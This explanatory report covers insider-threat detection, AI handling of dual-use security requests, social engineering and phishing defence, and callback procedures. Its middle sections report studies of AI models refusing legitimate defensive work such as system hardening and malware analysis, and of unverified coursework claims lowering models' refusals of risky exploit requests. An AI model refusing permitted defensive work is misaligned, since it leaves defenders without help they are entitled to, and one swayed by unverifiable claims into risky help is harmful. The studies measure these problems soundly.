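Research on insider threats deals with this harder case, in which an employee misuses access that the organisation gave them. Much of it relies on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, a set of artificial logs of logins, emails, web visits and file access. *MambaITD* (2025), which tests a detection model on this dataset, counts 7,323 anomalous events among 32,770,222 in one version, or about 1 in 4,500. The logs cover 1,000 users over 17 months, so a detector that caught every anomalous event but also flagged 1% of normal events would raise more than 600 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alerts would be real.

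*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 381 ordinary logs and 4 insider logs. Both models found all four insider logs, but GPT-4o raised considerably more false alarms than Claude. Accuracy is as misleading here as in ordinary triage, so *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) reports a measure built from precision and recall as its main result.

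One way to reduce the load is to combine weak signals about each person over time instead of flagging individual events. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that its system, which judges each person on several kinds of log, found insiders in CERT data more reliably than a simple rule-based method and cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6.3, which is still about 2,300 a year. Another method in the comparison raised only one false alarm every two or three days, but it found almost none of the insiders.

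The paper calls CERT a real enterprise dataset, but *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which offers a newer synthetic benchmark, and Ndichu and colleagues both describe it as synthetic. Whether the data is real affects what the results can establish. In synthetic data, the designers decide who is malicious and generate behaviour to match, so every label is correct. A real company learns an employee's intent only from an investigation, if at all, and its records of "harmless" behaviour include any thefts that nobody noticed.

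The data also lack the evidence that settled the ten-server case. *OrgForge-IT* notes that CERT contains no work tickets or chat messages. Microsoft's GUIDE, the largest public alert dataset listed by Ndichu and colleagues, contains real incidents but not the context of the investigations. Detectors built on either can learn what is unusual, but an employee who downloads hundreds of files before leaving the company may be stealing them or handing over a project.

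A false alarm about a person also does more harm than one about a computer. It can expose private messages, damage a career and make colleagues less willing to report their own mistakes. An analyst can limit that harm by starting with evidence they can check without accusing anyone, such as the project's handover plan, and involving the person's manager or the legal department only if that evidence doesn't explain the activity.

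### When an AI model has to judge its user

AI models face the same problem when someone asks for help with security work, because the answer to a dual-use request helps a defender and an attacker equally. For example, an analyst who wants to remove a piece of malware and a criminal who wants to copy it may both ask how it survives a restart.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had this problem in July 2026, after agents from an OpenAI security test broke into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large numbers of real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials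 in the logs never left the company.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such refusals happen. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refused 12.2% of them overall, and Claude refused 19.5%.

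The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. Refusals also varied by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claiming authorisation made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of prompts with a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers removed the claims from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%. The models refused 50% of prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse more often when a prompt includes such a claim because attackers often make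 it falsely.

The reported rates are probably too high because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and counted evasive advice as refusal. In a sample of 200 responses, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while human judges labelled 35%. The prompts with and without attack vocabulary also asked for different things, so the words alone may not explain the whole ratio. The rewriting test is stronger evidence about authorisation because it kept the tasks the same.

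Some of these refusals are ordinary errors, while others come closer to the limit of what a model can judge from the request alone. Instructions for hardening a server give an attacker very little, so a model could safely answer without knowing who asked. A working password-guessing tool is harder to judge because the same code serves a student exercise and a break-in. Siddik (2026) notes in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that filters in general face this problem, since a responder and an attacker may submit identical material.

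### The same request in different contexts and at different stages

Newer models still have this problem. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 430 vulnerable programs and asked for three things in separate sessions: an explanation of the flaw, a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and an exploit that uses it to do damage. Security experts rated how far each proof of concept would take an attacker towards a working attack. The researchers counted the explanations and the 157 least dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and the remaining proofs of concept and all the exploits as risky.

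Five of the seven closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. They refused every request for a proof of concept, dangerous or not. A fixed rule that explained flaws and refused everything else would have scored slightly better than GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten models. Nearly all the closed models' refusals came from the providers' filters, not from the models' own answers.

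The three models with public weights rarely refused and completed 59–64% of the risky requests. When a closed model refuses, attackers can use one of these instead, as Hugging Face's defenders did.

Saebo and colleagues also added a sentence of context to a smaller set of requests, saying, for example, that the user was doing coursework or worked on a security team. This barely changed how most of the five models responded. But the unverified claim about coursework lowered Opus 5.5's help with safe requests from 53% to 37%, and it lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests from 55% to 21%.

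Earlier turns in a conversation can have a similar effect. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent 50 ambiguous security questions to eight models. The models complied with 75.3% of the questions when asked directly, 57.8% after an invented history in which the assistant had refused the same question, and 81.0% after one in which it had agreed. Neither history contained new evidence about the user's purpose.

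Agents can run tools, so they could investigate before deciding whether to refuse a task. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In one test, the researchers placed obviously artificial practice pages behind the web addresses of real organisations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two OpenAI models refused every task, apparently because of the addresses. In a more realistic test built on the live websites of critical services, such as healthcare and government, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. An agent found out what the target was and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

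That is a failure to collect available evidence, and better agents could fix it. But finding out that a website belongs to a hospital would not show whether the hospital had hired the user to test it. Jones and colleagues accept that agents cannot reliably verify authorisation, and propose that agents always refuse to attack some kinds of critical infrastructure.

### Judging requests by likely harm and benefit

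A provider that cannot identify the attackers can still choose a sensible policy. Let q be the share of people sending a given request who mean harm. Let B be the benefit of answering a defender and M the extra harm that results from answering an attacker. By the same reasoning as for automatic containment, answering does more good than harm when q is below

B / (B + M)

If an answer is worth $100 to a defender and adds $9,900 of harm when an attacker uses it, the provider should answer only if fewer than 1% of the people asking are attackers. Only the harm that the answer adds counts, so if a freely available model gives nearly the same help, the added harm might fall to $900, which would raise the threshold to 10%.

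Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose five properties for estimating these quantities from the content of a request:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much technical expertise the answer would supply
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for it

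The framework is designed to ignore the user's stated purpose. Linder and colleagues show why with two requests to copy files that contain credentials and then delete the logs. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other because the requests were introduced differently. Under the framework, both would get the same answer. The framework would also treat some similar-looking requests differently. For example, making a program start automatically is a routine task on Windows, but it is rarer and harder to detect on a network device.

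To use the framework, a provider would need experts to rate many requests and an automatic system, not yet built, to apply their ratings. The researchers' experts disagreed on some properties, especially how common a request is, because they had worked in different organisations. An attacker could also divide a dangerous task into parts that each look harmless. Under the framework, a provider would refuse a defender whose legitimate work is rare and dangerous, just as it would refuse an attacker.

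### Vetting the user

Vetting users lowers q. Suppose 2% of the people who send the request in the earlier example are attackers. That is above the 1% threshold, so the provider should refuse. If the provider vets users first, and only 0.1% of those it approves are attackers, it should answer the approved users.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, works on this principle. By May 2026 it included hundreds of organisations and thousands of individuals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without the usual external filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI verifies identity, monitors use and requires legal declarations.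 From September 2026, individual members also had to log in with a physical security key.

OpenAI tested the levels on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

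Blue made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused after OpenAI removed the filters. The test provides little evidence about everyday defence, such as reading logs or analysing malware, which is what OpenAI recommends Blue for. The figures are OpenAI's own, and they measure whether the model answered, not whether the right people got access. OpenAI has not published how many attackers it approved or how many defenders it turned away.

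Vetting takes time that a team under attack does not have. OpenAI reviews each application, and its June 2026 guidance said that neither a purchase nor a contract guaranteed access to its specialised model. Smaller organisations may have to hire an approved firm instead. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) names 16 such firms and notes that their clients never receive the models themselves. The safeguards also vary by contract, so a client should ask which ones apply to its systems.

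A vetted user can still misuse the model, because vetting establishes who the user is and what work they usually do, but not the purpose of a particular request. The dishonest engineer from the ten-server example would pass an identity check, and an attacker who took over an approved account would inherit its permissions. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the measures are not expected to prevent all misuse.

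A SOC should therefore apply for access before it needs it, and check what the access covers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises teams to test commercial models on real malicious material before an incident and to keep a model they can run themselves.

### Sending flagged requests to a person

Human review could in principle handle the cases the other two methods get wrong. Its cost depends mainly on volume. In a hypothetical example, if a provider received a million security requests a day and flagged 1% of them, spending ten minutes on each flagged request would take about 1,670 hours a day, or roughly 210 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. This is why a provider would want to reserve human review for a small share of requests.

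Human review also causes delays. Hugging Face needed answers about a large set of logs within hours, and waiting in a review queue would have removed much of the advantage of using AI. Review may also let a stranger read a victim's logs, including passwords and customer data.

More seriously, a reviewer at the provider may have only the request to read, and so face the same limit as the filter. Experts don't fully agree even about content. In Saebo and colleagues' study, three experts rated how close each proof of concept came to a usable attack. Any two of them agreed on the exact rating, on a four-point scale, 52.5% of the time, and on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. If two reviewers would decide nearly one case in five differently, whether some users get an answer or a refusal will depend on who is on shift.

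A reviewer inside the user's organisation has more information about the user's intent than the provider does. For example, a security manager can check the incident record and see that an analyst who submitted malware is working on an infection from that morning. The provider could therefore let approved organisations review their own staff's flagged requests, and audit a sample of their decisions. This would cost the provider less, but it would fail if the manager were dishonest or approved everything.

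### Whether people can read intent

There is good evidence that people judge intent badly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents on lie detection, covering 24,483 judges. The judges tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly classified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

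In the ten-server example, the probability of an attack was 44% before the call. Suppose the analyst judges only whether the engineer sounds honest, and does so as well as Bond and DePaulo's average judge. That judge thinks 47% of liars and 39% of truth-tellers are lying, a ratio of 1.2. The probability of an attack therefore rises to about 48% if the engineer seems to be lying and falls to about 40% if the engineer seems honest. Neither result would change what the analyst should do.

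In the laboratory studies, the speakers were often strangers with little to lose, whereas at work a manager may know an engineer well and have weeks to investigate. But familiarity does not clearly help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo also found that people tend to regard those they are talking to as honest, which is dangerous when an analyst is on the phone with a thief.

Defenders of human review can reply that reviewers' advantage comes from being able to gather outside evidence, ask questions and be held accountable for the result, rather than from reading faces or voices. These three claims are not equally strong.

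Outside evidence clearly helps in judging intent, but software can use it too. In the ten-server case, checking the ticket moved the probability from 2% to either 16% or 0.1%, and software can search tickets faster than an analyst. People keep an advantage where the evidence exists only in someone's memory, or where the organisation has good reason not to give an AI access to it, as with personnel files. That advantage will shrink as organisations connect more of their records.

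Questions help when the answer is useful whether or not the person is honest. If the engineer denies installing the service, either someone else used the account or the engineer is lying, and the SOC should act either way. If the engineer confirms installing it, the analyst learns less, because a dishonest engineer would say the same. The analyst then has to ask for something they can check, such as the name of the approver or the location of the original file. An AI could send the same questions, but a person may be better at noticing that an answer makes no technical sense. The analyst also has to make sure they are talking to the real engineer, since an attacker may be impersonating them.

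Accountability is a reason to leave some of these decisions with people. An employee accused of theft, for example, should be able to challenge a named person who can explain the evidence and reverse the decision. But accountability does not by itself make a judgement more accurate. Someone who expects blame for a missed attack may investigate more carefully, or may refuse every unusual request.

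The studies of insiders and dual-use requests do not test the reply directly, because none compares reviewers who can make enquiries with reviewers who see only the record. A SOC could make that comparison with its own closed cases. One group of analysts would get the original alert, a second would also get the tickets and rotas, and a third could question the staff involved. Giving an AI the same tickets and rotas as the second group would show how much of the benefit came from the evidence and how much from the person.

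## Handling suspected social engineering

In the ten-server case, a phone call to the engineer could settle most of the doubt, because the engineer would deny an installation that an intruder had made. A call is less useful after social engineering, because the attacker has persuaded a real employee to do something the employee is allowed to do, and the employee will truthfully confirm having done it.

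Suppose an attacker calls the help desk, claims to be an employee with a broken phone, and persuades a worker to reset the employee's password and register a new device for login codes. The log shows an authorised worker doing a routine task from the usual computer, during office hours, with a ticket. Every field would be the same if the caller really were the employee, because the log doesn't contain the conversation in which the deception took place. An analyst who questions the reset has to ask who requested it and how the worker checked the caller's identity, as well as whether the worker did it.

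The attacker's next steps may also look legitimate. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026) describes several intrusions that the security research and response group Cisco Talos investigated in the third quarter of 2026. In one, a caller got an employee to open a session in Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-support program. Remote-management software already on the network then ran commands to install a package from an outside address, and the intrusion ended in ransomware. In these cases, the callers seem to have known little beyond names and email addresses. They also approached whoever might say yes, so extra protection for executives and administrators would have missed many of their targets.

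Detectors can still catch what the attacker does after the deception. In the Quick Assist case, the attackers spent several days copying data, which gave the defenders time to notice. Defenders may not have that time after a fraudulent payment, because the attacker already has the money.

### Slow conversations, several channels and fluent text

Some conversations become harmful only after several messages. An attacker posing as a technician might ask whether email has been slow, then offer to look at the settings, and only then request remote access. A filter that scores each message separately would detect little wrong before the last one, and by then the employee may trust the attacker after several ordinary exchanges.

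Attackers also move between channels. *Hackers bury inboxes in spam then show up on Microsoft Teams* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scheme in which attackers flood a target's inbox with spam, then pose as IT support in a chat and offer to fix the problem. The mail filter records only the spam and the chat system only the conversation, so neither has a record of the whole attack.

A call to an employee's own phone may leave no record with the company. Markovic (2026) reports in *Attackers call employees' personal phones to break into Microsoft 365 accounts* that attackers have used such calls to get into accounts and copy files. The number on the screen is no protection, because callers can fake it to match the company's real help desk, as Heaton (2026) points out in a consultant's blog post, *The call that comes from your own IT desk*.

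Voice phishing now accounts for more of the intrusions investigated by Mandiant, a large security company owned by Google, than email phishing does. Mandiant attributed 11% of intrusions in 2025 to voice phishing and 6% to email phishing, according to Hurley's *How one telecom company handled phone phishing and a CEO faker*.

The text of phishing emails has also lost many of its old warning signs. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared about 18,000 AI-written phishing emails, based on people's public Instagram posts, with 3,937 targeted phishing emails that people had reported. AI judges, whose ratings closely matched those of human annotators on a sample, found natural language in 51% of the reported emails and nearly all of the AI-written ones. They found personal details in 8.6% of the reported emails and 75–92% of the AI-written ones, depending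 on the model. Advice to look for clumsy grammar and "Dear customer" is of little use against such emails.

### How well people detect phishing

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) tested 30 people on 146 emails to an invented energy company. The researchers wrote the emails with ChatGPT, usually in pairs of one legitimate and one phishing message on the same subject, such as a payroll change. After a short course on nine warning signs, participants recognised 74.7% of the phishing emails and 88.8% of the legitimate ones.

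Participants relied heavily on surface features such as links, urgent wording and outside senders. They caught phishing emails more often when the emails had more of these features, but the same features made them more likely to reject legitimate emails. Their confidence was a weak guide to accuracy, averaging 80 out of 100 when they were right and 70 when they were wrong.

Nearly half the emails in the study were phishing, a far higher share than most employees receive. If 1% of emails were phishing and people had the same error rates, only one in sixteen of the emails they flagged would be phishing.

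An attacker can also send the same email to many people. If ten employees each have a 25.3% chance of mistaking it for a legitimate message, and their errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be fooled. But at least one will almost certainly recognise it. A quick way to report suspicious messages lets the SOC warn the others, provided someone acts on the first report before they respond to the email.

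More training may not help much. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees by Rozema and Davis, in which neither lectures nor interactive lessons significantly reduced how often people clicked on phishing links.

Personalised text makes the task even harder. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails were on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants rated AI-written phishing emails 2.75 on average, slightly below the 3.11 they gave harmless emails. Another group rated real phishing emails 4.44 on average.

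That gap probably overstates AI's advantage. Someone had already recognised and reported the real phishing emails, so the sample left out those that fooled everyone. The raters were also not the people whose posts the AI had used. A real target might find a message about their own holiday more convincing, or might notice a mistake in it, such as the wrong hotel.

### How well models detect it

Winokur and colleagues also trained ordinary text classifiers on their emails. The best one was right about 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for people. But its training and test emails came from the same small set by the same writers, so it may have learned the writers' habits as well as the signs of phishing. A filter in a real company would lack this advantage.

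For language models, the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Litvak gave 11 models 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing, and asked each model to block the email or let it through. The emails stayed the same while the standing instructions changed:

| Instructions to the model | Phishing let through | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
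| Balance security and convenience | 30% | 30% |
| Do the task, with no further guidance | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

These are averages over all 11 models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, let through less than 1% of phishing with one set of instructions and 97% with another. The efficiency instructions were worse on both measures than no guidance, so a company that tells its email assistant to avoid delays may miss more attacks and block more mail.

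Litvak then told the models to check whether the sender's address and the link used the same domain. GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. However, the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails that linked to other domains, for example to shared documents, the model blocked 72. Organisations should therefore test a detector's instructions on their own mail, and again whenever someone edits the instructions.

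Live conversation is a harder test because the model has to act before the victim does. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 artificial conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. Five models read each conversation in up to five stages. At each stage, the model had to choose whether to continue, ask for verification, warn the user or stop. It also had to identify what was wrong: the contact's identity, their control of the property, a lack of evidence, or the route for the payment and documents.

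| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened and first named the right problem | Intervened in legitimate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

The problem a warning names determines what the user checks next. In some of the scams, the contact could be a real person with no right to let the flat. Claude intervened in 51 of the 60 conversations involving these scams, but the first problem it named was the right one in only 16. A user who followed its other warnings might have verified the contact's identity, found it genuine and paid. The same mistake is possible at work, where a caller may be a real contractor who has no right to the account they want reset.

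Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest of the five models and did much better than the others, so newer models may do better still. But the scammer's messages were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would respond to a warning, perhaps by offering a forged document.

### People and models together

An AI assistant can help people without much security experience, though the evidence is thin. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people judge three emails alone and three with help from Llama2-7B, an old and fairly weak model.

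| Who judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Model alone | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| People with the model | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The model caught all the phishing but raised too many false alarms, and people could reject some of those. But the improvement over people alone is small and is based on only about 100 judgements in each condition.

People followed the model's advice more often when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right. In 14 cases, they corrected a mistake after receiving correct advice. In 3, they gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one, and in 8, they ignored correct advice and stayed wrong. An assistant that overstates its confidence could cause more mistakes than it corrects.

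Together, these studies support using models to screen large volumes of messages first, because a tested filter can apply the same standard to every email. People are more useful when judging a message requires information it doesn't contain. For example, an accounts clerk may know that a supplier never changes its bank details mid-contract. None of the studies measured that kind of knowledge, because participants judged emails meant for someone else. The studies may therefore underestimate how well real employees spot phishing, though they may also overestimate it because people asked to look for phishing are more alert than people trying to clear an inbox.

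A person and a model work best together when the model points to something the person can check. For example, telling a clerk that the account number differs from the one on the last invoice is more useful than saying the email is probably safe, which provides nothing to check and discourages the clerk from looking further.

### The person in the loop is also a target

Putting a person in charge of the decision gives the attacker someone to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, since revised) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI has become, in which 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 text conversations.

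In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did.

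In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

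This research did not test fraud. The participants had volunteered for a discussion, had little to lose and were not guarding anyone's account. Much of the AI's advantage might also disappear on the telephone, where it could not deliver 294 words in a second. But an organisation should not assume that a help-desk worker or a SOC analyst will win an argument with a well-prepared impostor, so its procedure should give the right result even when the impostor is completely convincing.

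### Cases and the missing checks

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

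The employee would have prevented the loss by calling head office before the first transfer. The case also shows that several apparent witnesses may amount to only one piece of evidence, because all the colleagues on the screen came from the attacker who had arranged the call.

An intrusion in April 2025 disrupted the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) for weeks. M&S chairman Archie Norman told MPs at a hearing that July (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025) that the hackers got in on 17 April through a "sophisticated impersonation" of a third-party user and that the company detected them two days later (The Star, *M&S says April cyberattack caused by third-party impersonation*, 2025). The company expected to lose £300 million in operating profit (Irish Examiner, *M&S says April cyberattack caused by 'sophisticated impersonation' of third-party*).

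We can't tell from Norman's phrase what the impostor asked for, so identifying the missing check takes some inference. At some point, a person or system accepted the impostor as the real user without checking with that user through a separate channel.

Co-op, another British retailer attacked at about the same time, has given more detail. The attackers impersonated an employee, answered several security questions and got the employee's account reset, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook*. Co-op noticed malicious activity on the account about an hour later. Its help desk had relied on questions whose answers an attacker could find out, when it needed to contact the real employee.

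Attackers targeted ReliaQuest, a company that sells security services, in August 2026. *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (Markovic, 2026) gives the company's account. An employee entered a password on a caller's fake login page and approved the login prompt, but the attackers got no further because the system also required a trusted device. The criminal group ShinyHunters disputes this and claims deeper access. The employee did not call the IT department back before entering the password. If the company's account is right, the device check limited the damage.

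### A procedure for resets and payments

A help desk or finance team can use the same five steps for both kinds of request.

| Step | Password or login-device reset | Urgent payment or change of bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the conversation before changing anything | Send no money and leave the old bank details in place |
| Call back | Phone the employee on the number in the staff record | Phone the person who asked on their directory number, and the supplier on the number in the contract |
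| Get a second approval | Contact the employee's manager directly | Ask a finance manager who took no part in the conversation |
| Wait | Hold back sensitive access for several hours and notify the employee by other routes | Hold the payment until the next working day |
| Record | Note who confirmed or denied the request, and how the worker reached them | Note the same, along with the old and new bank details |

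If a callback rule covers every request, workers can follow it without first becoming suspicious, and they can say "I have to call you back" without accusing anyone of lying. The rule must also cover requests from senior staff, since attackers often impersonate them. Hurley describes how a receptionist at DirecTech, a company that manages IT for others, nearly bought $500 of gift cards for someone impersonating the chief executive. DirecTech now requires employees to call back on a second internal channel that records the conversation.

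The worker must take the call-back number from a record that existed before the request. A number in the email, on the caller's screen or in a recently edited profile may belong to the attacker. As in the ten-server case, the worker should ask an open question, because an impostor may have told the employee to expect a call and say yes.

A second approver adds protection only by checking something independently. If the manager approves because the first worker says "I've spoken to her, it's fine", deceiving the first worker is enough to get both approvals. The requester should also have no say in who the second approver is.

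The delay gives the real employee time to see the notification and object. In automatic containment, speed mattered because waiting gave the attacker more time. Here, waiting usually delays an honest person by a few hours, while acting at once may give the attacker something the organisation can't get back. An urgent request is therefore a reason to follow the procedure more carefully.

The record should go to the SOC whenever someone denies making a request, because the attacker may try another worker. The organisation can also use the records to track how many requests are fraudulent and how often honest employees fail the check.

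Software can enforce much of this. The reset tool can stay locked until a worker enters the result of the call-back, and the payment system can apply the delay automatically. An AI can compare bank details or detect that a staff phone number changed last week. It should not be allowed to waive the call, partly because attackers can deceive it too.

### Why another channel is better evidence than a sincere voice

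An impostor can write persuasively, act convincingly and use AI to change how their voice sounds, but none of this gives them control of the real employee's telephone, which they need to pass a call-back.

In an invented example, 1% of the callers who ask for a reset are impostors. An honest employee answers the call-back and confirms the request 90% of the time, while an impostor gets a confirmation 2% of the time, perhaps by taking over the employee's number. The probability that a confirmed request is fraudulent is then

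(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.02%

or about 1 in 4,500. If the worker instead judged only whether the caller sounded honest, with the accuracy of the average person in studies of lie detection, the probability for callers who passed would be about 0.9%, almost the same as before.

If nobody confirms the request when the worker calls back, the probability of fraud rises from 1% to about 9%, so most of these callers are still honest. The worker should refuse the reset for now but treat the caller as someone who probably needs help. If the real employee denies making the request, that is much stronger evidence of fraud and should start an investigation.

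### What the procedure costs and how it fails

Suppose a large company handles 50,000 resets a year and each call-back costs £5 in staff time, for a total of £250,000 a year. A loss as large as M&S's £300 million would equal 1,200 years of that spending. Few companies could lose so much, and call-backs would not stop every attack, but preventing even a much smaller loss would justify their cost.

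The burden on honest employees may be harder to accept. With the figures above, 10% of them, or about 5,000 a year, would not confirm by telephone. Many people ask for a reset because they have lost their phone. They need another way to confirm their identity, such as showing identification at an office or having a manager vouch for them in person. A hospital might give a locked-out doctor limited access to patient records after a colleague on the ward identifies them. Without such alternatives, workers who handle resets will start making exceptions that attackers will also request.

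An organisation can reduce the burden by requiring more steps for riskier requests. Every reset would need a call-back, since the callers in the Talos cases targeted ordinary staff as well. Only requests that register a new login device, affect an administrator or move a large sum would also need a second approver and a delay.

The call-back fails if the attacker controls the number. Criminals sometimes persuade a phone company to transfer a victim's number to a new SIM card, or get the number in the staff record changed before making their request. Changes to contact details therefore need their own check, and a call to a recently changed number should not count as verification. Staff also need a copy of the directory that they can reach when the network is down.

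A call-back can also fail when everyone on the call tells the truth. A chief financial officer may confirm a payment because a false supplier has deceived the officer too. The call establishes that the officer made the request, but not that the bank account belongs to the supplier, so the payment procedure includes a second call. A call-back also wouldn't stop a malicious insider.

Finally, the procedure does not cover an employee who gives a caller a password or opens a remote session without contacting the help desk. Talos recommends hardware security keys, which work only with the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture anything usable from them. But if the help desk can register a new key after a telephone call, an attacker will ask for one, so a company that buys the keys still needs the call-back.

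## Making strategic decisions during an incident

Strategic decisions weigh security against an organisation's other aims, and a named person is accountable for them. They require judgement as well as facts, because two competent directors can agree on every technical detail of an attack and still disagree about whether the danger justifies stopping a factory.

### Five strategic decisions

| Decision | What an AI system usually doesn't know | Who has the authority | What the AI can prepare |
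|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down production | Which orders can wait, and whether a sudden stop would damage machinery or endanger people | Head of operations or chief executive | A list of affected systems, and options with estimated costs |
| Pay a ransom | Whether the criminals will keep their word, and how the directors weigh funding crime against the firm's survival | Chief executive and board, with legal advice | A test of the backups and an estimate of recovery time |
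| Tell regulators and customers | What the company has promised in private, and how much it will say before it is sure | Chief executive or head of legal | A timeline, a list of deadlines and draft notices |
| Name the attacker | What governments know from secret sources, and what an accusation would cost the firm | Chief executive, often after talking to the government | A comparison with earlier attacks, including evidence that points elsewhere |
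| Accept a known risk | How large a loss the owners are willing to bear | The executive responsible for the system | A description of the flaw and the cost of fixing it |

An AI with access to the order book and delivery schedule might estimate the cost of a stoppage better than most managers. But it would have no authority to commit the company, and nobody could dismiss it or call it before an inquiry. The organisation can therefore let the AI estimate the cost while managers decide whether to stop work.

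Suppose attackers demand a ransom from a hospital, and an AI tests the backups and finds that restoring them will take six days. The hospital's leaders need that estimate, but they still have to judge whether six days of cancelled operations are worse than paying criminals who may use the money to attack another hospital. The criminals may also supply a decryption key that doesn't work, or publish the stolen data anyway. Sanctions can make it illegal to pay certain groups, so lawyers may need a private assessment of who the attacker is long before the hospital considers naming anyone in public.

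### How good the preparation is

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on the technical work that precedes these decisions. The researchers broke into ten servers and gave each model copies of the disks, with alerts and scan results from a security product. The models had to explain each intrusion and write a repair plan. Three AI judges marked the results against 280 checkpoints that security experts designed.

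The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and fixed everything on even one server. All 23 models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 percentage points. The models tended to propose only the obvious first fix. On average, they found only 58.8% of what they should have about persistence, the methods an intruder uses to keep access after a restart or a password change.

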